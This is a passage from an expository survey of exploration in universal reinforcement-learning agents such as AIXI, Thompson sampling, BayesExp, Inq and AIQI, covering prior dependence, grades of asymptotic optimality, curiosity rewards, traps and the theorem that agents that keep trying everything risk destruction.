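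In the learning process, both play safe for ever. Each waits for the other to gamble first, because it could then see the third player's choice without gambling itself. After n matches without a gamble, each expects to wait another n + 2 matches. This growing delay might eventually persuade one of them to gamble, but the third player's other moves make gambling look worse. In every match the third player visibly moves left or right, and it always goes left. Under the priors, a player who tends to go left is also likely to make the later choice that hurts the observer. The first player's estimate of the gamble's value therefore falls from 0.175 to 0.085 over ten matches, and continues towards 1/15. The third player would actually choose between 0 and 1 at random, so either gamble is worth 0.5, and each of the two players forgoes 0.1 per match by playing safe, however patient they are.

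These priors fail the condition because the link is too strong. As the probability of a right move approaches zero, the density goes to zero for some later behaviour of the third player but not for other behaviour, which never happens with a product of Dirichlet densities. The example also contradicts a claim in a 2022 paper by Fudenberg, He and Daniel Clark, which suggests that it is easy to mistake a prior of this kind for a harmless one. Fudenberg and He leave open whether complete independence between sources would be enough without a further condition on the prior's shape.

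### A first action that cannot be undone

In Fudenberg and He's model, no action changes what the agent can do at the next step. Hutter's ergodic processes allow lasting effects, but the agent can always recover from them. The class of all computable environments also includes some where the agent can't recover.

In the first environment, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step if its first action is "left" and 0 at every step if its first action is "right", whatever it does later. In the second environment, the rewards are swapped. A policy that begins with "left" with probability q has value q in the first environment and 1 − q in the second, so in at least one of them it gets at most half the maximum value. The discount factor doesn't affect these values because the reward is the same at every step.

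Patience would help if the mistake were temporary. Suppose the wrong action led to 1,000 steps of zero reward, followed by a reward of 1 forever. The agent would then lose a fraction 1 − γ^1000 of the total value, which is almost everything at γ = 0.99, about 10% at γ = 0.9999 and about 0.1% at γ = 0.999999. If the zeros never end, the agent loses all of the value at every γ.

Hutter notes that some classes of environments have no self-optimising policy, and these two environments form such a class. The same is true of any larger class that contains both, including the class of all computable environments. No policy, Bayesian or not, is self-optimising in both environments, so a condition on the prior can't solve the problem unless it excludes one of them.

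Suppose one agent gives the first environment a probability of 0.51 and the second 0.49, while another agent has these probabilities reversed. The first agent goes left and the second goes right. After one reward, both know which environment they are in, and from then on they make the same correct forecasts about what any action would bring. Their priors have washed out of their beliefs, but one agent receives 1 at every step and the other receives 0. Which way AIXI goes could depend on whether the reference machine makes one environment's program a single bit shorter than the other's.

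Whether the unlucky agent has failed depends on the standard. It has lost everything it could have achieved from the start. But under asymptotic optimality, the agent is compared only with the best that is still achievable. After the wrong first action, the best achievable value is 0, which is what the agent gets, so by that standard it is doing as well as possible.

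## Should a learner be made to explore until its prior stops mattering?

If a Bayes-optimal agent stops experimenting too early, its designer can add a rule that keeps it experimenting, whatever its prior. Researchers have described several such agents in theory, and some provably end up acting almost optimally in every computable environment, regardless of which reference machine defines their prior. But an agent that keeps trying everything also keeps trying actions that might destroy it, so researchers disagree about whether an agent that stops exploring is making a mistake.

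### Grades of asymptotic optimality

These guarantees concern the gap between the best value the agent could still achieve and the value of its own policy. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the gap to tend to zero with probability one. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the gap's average over time tend to zero, also with probability one. Asymptotic optimality in mean requires the expected gap to tend to zero in every environment of the class, so the agent may keep making serious mistakes if they become less and less likely.

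The strong grade implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent with one lever that always gives a reward of 1 and another that always gives 0. The agent pulls the bad lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It makes 20 mistakes in the first million steps, so the average gap tends to zero. But at γ = 0.9 the gap at each of those steps is certain to be at least 0.1, so the expected gap does not tend to zero.

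### What is possible

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, which extends Orseau's point about AIXI beyond Bayesian agents. Suppose that "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0, and let γ be 0.9. Whenever an agent starts a run of three downs, its value is at most about 0.36, when always going up would give it 0.5. A strongly optimal agent must therefore make its last such run before some step T. A second environment is identical until T, but after T, three downs in a row unlock a reward of 1 for the third down and every later down. A deterministic agent has the same history in both environments, so it acts the same way and never unlocks the reward. Its value is then at most 0.5, while always going down would be worth about 0.8.

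The second environment is defined using T, so the proof works only for a policy whose last run comes at a predictable step, which rules out a policy that randomizes.

No deterministic computable policy is weakly optimal. If a program computes π, another program can compute an environment that gives reward 1 for every action except the one π would take, so π gets no reward there. Putnam's construction works the same way against computable predictors.

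Whether a deterministic policy can be weakly optimal also depends on the discount function. If the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age, and Lattimore and Hutter show that no deterministic policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal. The agent at step t would have to explore for about t steps to find rewards that unlock only after a long run, and runs of that length use up a fixed share of its life. A growing horizon helped Bayesian agents in ergodic processes, where the time needed to repair a mistake stays bounded, but in the class of all computable environments it also lengthens the experiments the agent has to make.

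For geometric discounting, "Asymptotically Optimal Agents" constructs a policy that is weakly optimal in every deterministic computable environment. The policy usually acts optimally for the first environment on a list that fits the history. At step n, with probability 1/n, it starts a burst of about ln n random actions. The bursts eventually become longer than the agent's horizon, and random actions sooner or later reproduce any plan of that length, so a mistake in the agent's model that loses substantial reward can't last forever. On average, the bursts take up only about a hundred of the first million steps.

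"Sooner or later" can mean an extremely long time. At γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 5%, the horizon is 29 steps. If there are two actions and only one sequence of 29 would reveal the mistake, a random burst produces that sequence about once in 537 million tries. The policy starts only about ln n bursts in its first n steps, so it would need roughly e^537,000,000 steps to start 537 million bursts.

### Thompson sampling

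A less wasteful method dates from 1933, when William Thompson proposed it for bandits. The version that Leike and colleagues study repeats two steps:

1. Draw one environment at random, using the posterior probabilities.
2. Follow the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, updating the posterior along the way.

The tolerance that defines the horizon slowly shrinks, so the agent looks further ahead over time.

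A Bayes-optimal agent averages over its hypotheses, so a hypothesis with a small weight may never change its decision. A Thompson sampler instead acts on one hypothesis at a time, drawn from its posterior. If there is no evidence against a hypothesis, it keeps its weight, and the agent will keep drawing it until the hypothesis has been tested.

The pessimist's Beta(1,9) prior gives the right lever a 1/512 probability of being better. With this prior, a Bayes-optimal agent at γ = 0.9 never pulls that lever, but a Thompson sampler that keeps to each draw for 29 steps first tries it after about 15,000 steps on average. A typical stretch of 29 pulls then brings 20 successes, which raises the sampler's forecast from 0.10 to 0.54 and the chance that its next draw favours the right lever to about 0.69. Thompson sampling overcomes a dogmatic prior in a similar way. With ε = 1/1024, the agent draws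 something other than the threatening environment about once in 1,025 draws, and a single reward after a deviation refutes the threat.

Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class of environments, under any prior that gives the true one a positive weight. (The levers, with their prior densities, fall outside the theorem, but the mechanism is the same.) The proof starts from on-policy convergence. Since the agent may draw any hypothesis that keeps a positive weight, its own policy always includes some chance of following that hypothesis's best policy. Its forecasts of its own future can therefore converge only if the surviving hypotheses also agree about what those policies would bring. Let ρ be the environment it draws at a late step. With high probability,

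best value in μ ≈ value in ρ of μ's best policy ≤ best value in ρ ≈ value in μ of ρ's best policy.

The policy that the agent is about to follow is therefore nearly as good in the true environment as the best one.

Strong optimality fails because the agent commits to each hypothesis it draws. Suppose staying at home gives a reward of 1/2, while a detour gives none but might, from some unknown step on, lead to something better. The agent infinitely often draws a hypothesis under which the detour is worthwhile and sets out. After the first step it would do better to turn back, but it carries on, and at γ = 0.9 its value is then at least 0.045 below optimal. Leike and colleagues leave open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal, although Cohen and colleagues later describe it as weakly optimal.

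### From asymptotic optimality to regret

Asymptotic optimality compares the agent's performance with the best it can still achieve. Regret, which is undiscounted here, is the total reward the agent has lost compared with following the best policy from the start. To derive a result about regret from asymptotic optimality, Leike and colleagues assume that the environment is recoverable. Suppose one agent follows the worst possible policy for t steps and then switches to the best one, while another acts optimally throughout. In a recoverable environment, the difference between the values they can expect from step t onward tends to zero as t grows.

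If, in addition, the discount weights are positive and decreasing and the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age, then any agent that is optimal in mean has sublinear regret, meaning its regret per step tends to zero. Thompson sampling then achieves the best possible long-run average reward.

Recoverability is hard to satisfy under geometric discounting. The horizon stays fixed, so mistakes have to become quicker to repair over time, and even a small environment in which the agent can always return to its earlier state may not meet the condition. With discount weights proportional to e^(−√t)/√t, the horizon grows roughly like √t, and such environments do meet it.

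Thompson sampling can also lose a lot of reward while it learns. Adapting an example from the same paper, suppose arm 1 of a bandit gives a reward of 0.999, one of 1,000 other arms gives 1, and the rest give nothing. At γ = 0.99, a Bayes-optimal agent pulls arm 1 forever and gets 0.001 less per step than it would from the best arm. A different arm is best under each hypothesis, so a Thompson sampler that redraws after each failure tries about 500 arms before finding the best one. After that, it gets 0.001 more per step than the Bayes-optimal agent, so it needs about half a million steps to make up the loss.

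### Exploring for information

BayesExp, an agent from Tor Lattimore's 2013 thesis, separates exploring from earning reward. In the revised version that Cohen and colleagues describe, the agent calculates how much it could expect a burst of exploration to change its posterior, measured by relative entropy. If the expected change exceeds a threshold that falls over time, the agent explores in the way it expects to yield the most information. Otherwise it acts Bayes-optimally.

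Exploration becomes rare if the prior has finite entropy, because there is only a finite amount to learn. With an entropy of 100 bits, the agent can expect at most 10,000 bursts of exploration with an expected information gain of a hundredth of a bit each. When it isn't exploring, its beliefs about every course of action are approximately right, including those it doesn't take. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal on any reference machine, provided the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

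A later agent, Inq, sets its probability of exploring according to the information it expects to gain from exploratory bursts of various lengths. According to Cohen and colleagues, Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal under geometric discounting, so randomising gets around the impossibility proof for deterministic policies. The gap between the optimal value and Inq's value is an expectation over Inq's future random choices about whether to explore, so it can vanish even if Inq still explores occasionally.

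An agent that seeks information for its own sake also studies things that don't matter. Leike gives the example of three arms with average rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and −1. Each pull is equally informative, so a pure information seeker keeps returning to the third arm long after it is clearly the worst. His exploration potential counts only errors about the value of policies that might be best, so an agent trying to reduce it would focus on the first two arms. He proved that exploration potential must tend to zero for an agent to be optimal in mean, at least when every environment has a clearly unique best policy. Thompson sampling is closer to this ideal than BayesExp, since it tries only policies that are optimal under some hypothesis not yet ruled out.

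### An agent without a model of its environment

AIQI, an agent that Kim and Lee introduced in 2026, explores much more crudely. AIXI, Thompson sampling and BayesExp all use hypotheses about the environment, whereas AIQI predicts only the discounted reward that will follow each available action if it keeps behaving as it does. It learns by comparing these predictions with the rewards it later receives. It takes the action with the highest predicted reward, except that with a fixed probability τ it picks an action at random. These random choices are its only guaranteed exploration.

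Kim and Lee proved that for any ε above zero, suitable settings make the gap eventually stay within ε, with probability one. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, their theorem requires a τ of at most 0.0001, or one random choice in 10,000 steps. Since τ never falls, the probability of trying any plan of a given length never drops below a fixed minimum. A lasting error about any such plan would show up in the agent's predictions about its own behaviour, and those predictions converge. The fixed τ is also why the theorem only keeps the gap within ε and doesn't bring it to zero.

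The proof assumes that the agent's class of predictors includes the correct one. This is hard to satisfy because the correct predictor depends on AIQI's behaviour, which depends on its predictors. Kim and Lee point to a known solution that uses reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it.

AIQI also has to generate its own data. If it learns from a history that another policy produced, it evaluates each action as if that policy would choose all the later ones, and its choices may stay poor.

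### Curiosity rewards and the alarm

Designers often encourage exploration by giving the agent an extra "intrinsic" reward for curiosity. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows that an agent can maximise such rewards and still skip the most informative action.

Their example is a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup, the agent permanently chooses between two modes, inspection and play. In inspection mode, the agent learns at once whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display stays off. In play mode, the machine never gives it this answer, but the display keeps showing random digits and colours, and the agent can influence the digits by pressing buttons. The agent already knows the rule behind the display and can observe the alarm in both modes.

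An agent that inspects loses no information about the machine, because it can simulate the display by tossing coins, but an agent that plays can't reconstruct the startup answer, because however long the alarm has been silent, it may still sound later or never sound at all.

| What the reward pays for | Where the agent finds it | Choice that maximises the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely seen observations | The changing display | Play, if the agent counts rewards over 64 steps or more |
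| Observations that are hard to predict | The random display | Play, at every γ below 1 |
| Influence over future observations | The buttons | Play, at every γ below 1 |
| Information about how the machine will behave | The startup answer | Inspect, at every γ below 1 |

The first three rewards count randomness or control as knowledge. Rewarding information works better, but without discounting it gives the agent no reason to inspect. The total expected information is then 2 bits in either mode, because an agent that waits long enough will hear any alarm that is going to ring.

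How we measure a change in belief also matters. Suppose an agent can learn four random bits at once, or three of them one at a time. If the reward is the number of bits learned, the first option earns 4 and the second earns 3. If the reward is the total absolute change in the probabilities, the first earns 1.875 and the second earns 3, so the agent prefers to learn less in more steps.

Viteri and colleagues also prove that if there are finitely many possible worlds and each has a positive prior probability, an undiscounted reward for information always ranks a strictly more informative policy higher. But no reward can make an agent learn everything if the environment doesn't allow it. In another of their examples, the agent's first action reveals one of two bits, and the agent can never learn the other.

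### The price of trying everything

Cohen and colleagues proved that an asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability one, end up either destroyed or incapacitated. For a strongly optimal agent, the proof needs two assumptions:

- The agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment.
- In the true environment, the agent's value never approaches the maximum of 1. They call this the No Heaven assumption.
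"Incapacitated" means that destruction has stopped being accessible to the agent. Destruction is accessible if there is some computable plan and some recognisable situation that keeps recurring, and carrying out the plan from that situation would destroy the agent with at least some fixed probability.

The main step is to show that the agent tries every computable plan infinitely often, from every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose it carried out some plan only five times. Then consider an environment that is identical to the true one, except that the sixth attempt brings a reward of 1 at every step from then on. This environment is computable, and the agent's history fits it perfectly. Each time the agent is about to complete a sixth attempt and doesn't, it passes up a value of 1, while its own value stays below that by some margin. The gap fails to vanish, which contradicts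 the assumption that the agent is asymptotically optimal. (A further argument covers plans with many steps, where the agent might never come close to completing a sixth attempt.)

If we add a third lever that gives no reward and has a 1% chance of destroying the agent on each pull, the agent must keep trying it, because the next pull might open heaven. It has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 pulls and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. The theorem is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, because destruction then counts as accessible only if the dangerous situation recurs in a positive share of all steps.

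The agent can escape destruction only by becoming incapacitated, which here means becoming unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its normal capacity before this happened, but they accept that the word wouldn't suit a chess program. It also seems too harsh for an agent that has made its surroundings permanently safe, though such an agent would meet the definition.

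Cohen and colleagues note that the asymptotically optimal agents known in 2020 try everything even without the No Heaven assumption. AIQI does too, for the simpler reason that it acts at random at a fixed rate. If it keeps getting the chance to begin a fatal plan of a given length, it will eventually carry one out.

### Optimal inside a trap

Destruction doesn't count against the agent. As with the irreversible first action, an agent in an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal, as Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge. Its prior has stopped mattering only because its actions no longer make any difference.

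Leike and Hutter question whether weak optimality is a good standard, because an agent can achieve it by entering a trap where the best policy is simple and the rewards are terrible. They also object that BayesExp must explore even when it knows that its actions are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Sublinear regret is a better standard because it counts the reward an agent loses by entering a trap, but no agent can guarantee it unless the environment lets agents recover from mistakes.

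### Is lasting dependence on the prior a defect?

One answer is that the agent has done nothing wrong. A Bayes-optimal agent already counts the value of information when it chooses an action, so it expects any extra experiment to lower its total reward. Genewein and colleagues note that no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under the same prior. Cohen and colleagues think their theorem makes AIXI's decision to stop exploring seem reasonable. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have had to try, but he thought it unlikely and never did, even though it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity.

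Leike and Hutter reply that being optimal by one's own prior is too easy. A common measure of intelligence for such agents, proposed by Shane Legg and Hutter, is a policy's expected value under a universal mixture. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses AIXI's own reference machine. But any computable policy, including "do nothing", can score as close to the maximum as we like if we choose the reference machine to suit it. Suppose a machine gives weight 0.999 to an environment in which the first action decides between endless reward and none. Policies that start with the right action score above 0.999, and all others score below 0.001. A machine with the two actions swapped reverses the ranking.

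AIXI is Pareto optimal, but in the class of all computable environments, so is every other policy. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Every policy meets this standard because, for any two policies, there is an environment that rewards the first and punishes the second from the point where they differ. Leike and Hutter therefore call AIXI a relative theory of intelligence, because it depends on the choice of machine. They regard weak asymptotic optimality as the only nontrivial standard left, but they have doubts about it and leave open what a good standard would be.

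A defender of AIXI can accept all of this. The agent can judge actions only by its own prior, so learning that a prior based on another machine would rank policies differently gives it no reason to change its action. The criticism applies more strongly to the designer, who has to choose the machine before the agent exists and can't use the agent's beliefs to justify the choice.

Some conclude from this that universality is too weak a requirement for decisions, and that the designer has to find the right prior. Suppose two theories of physics fit all the evidence so far, and an experiment would tell them apart but would destroy the universe if the first were true. Whether to run it should depend on how probable the first theory is. A rule that forces a minimum amount of exploration, whatever the prior, ignores that probability. With a good prior, the agent would explore sensibly without being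 forced.

Alternatively, operators could make the agent try many things during a training period, so that any reasonable prior ends up in much the same place. But a bad prior might give a large weight to a world that is just like ours except that wonderful things happen if somebody blows up the Sun, and no safe training period would produce evidence against that hypothesis.

Nobody knows how to recognise the right prior. The search for a natural reference machine hasn't produced a definition, and some deny that a correct prior exists at all. As a practical substitute, Genewein and colleagues suggest collecting as much data as possible from the sources of interest and training an approximate universal predictor or agent on that data. The choice of machine should then matter less for whatever the data cover. But they warn that observing others' experience can be insufficient for learning to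 make decisions.

Cohen and colleagues offer a compromise with their agent Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more information Mentee expects to gain from letting the mentor act, the more likely it is to defer. When it doesn't defer, it acts Bayes-optimally. If its effective horizon stays bounded and its hypotheses include both the true environment and the mentor's actual policy, its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability that it defers tends to zero.

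This approach requires finding a trustworthy mentor instead of the right prior. That may be easier, since a mentor can be safe while being far from optimal. But Mentee is only guaranteed to match the mentor's performance. If the mentor never pulls the right lever, whether Mentee ever pulls it still depends on its prior.
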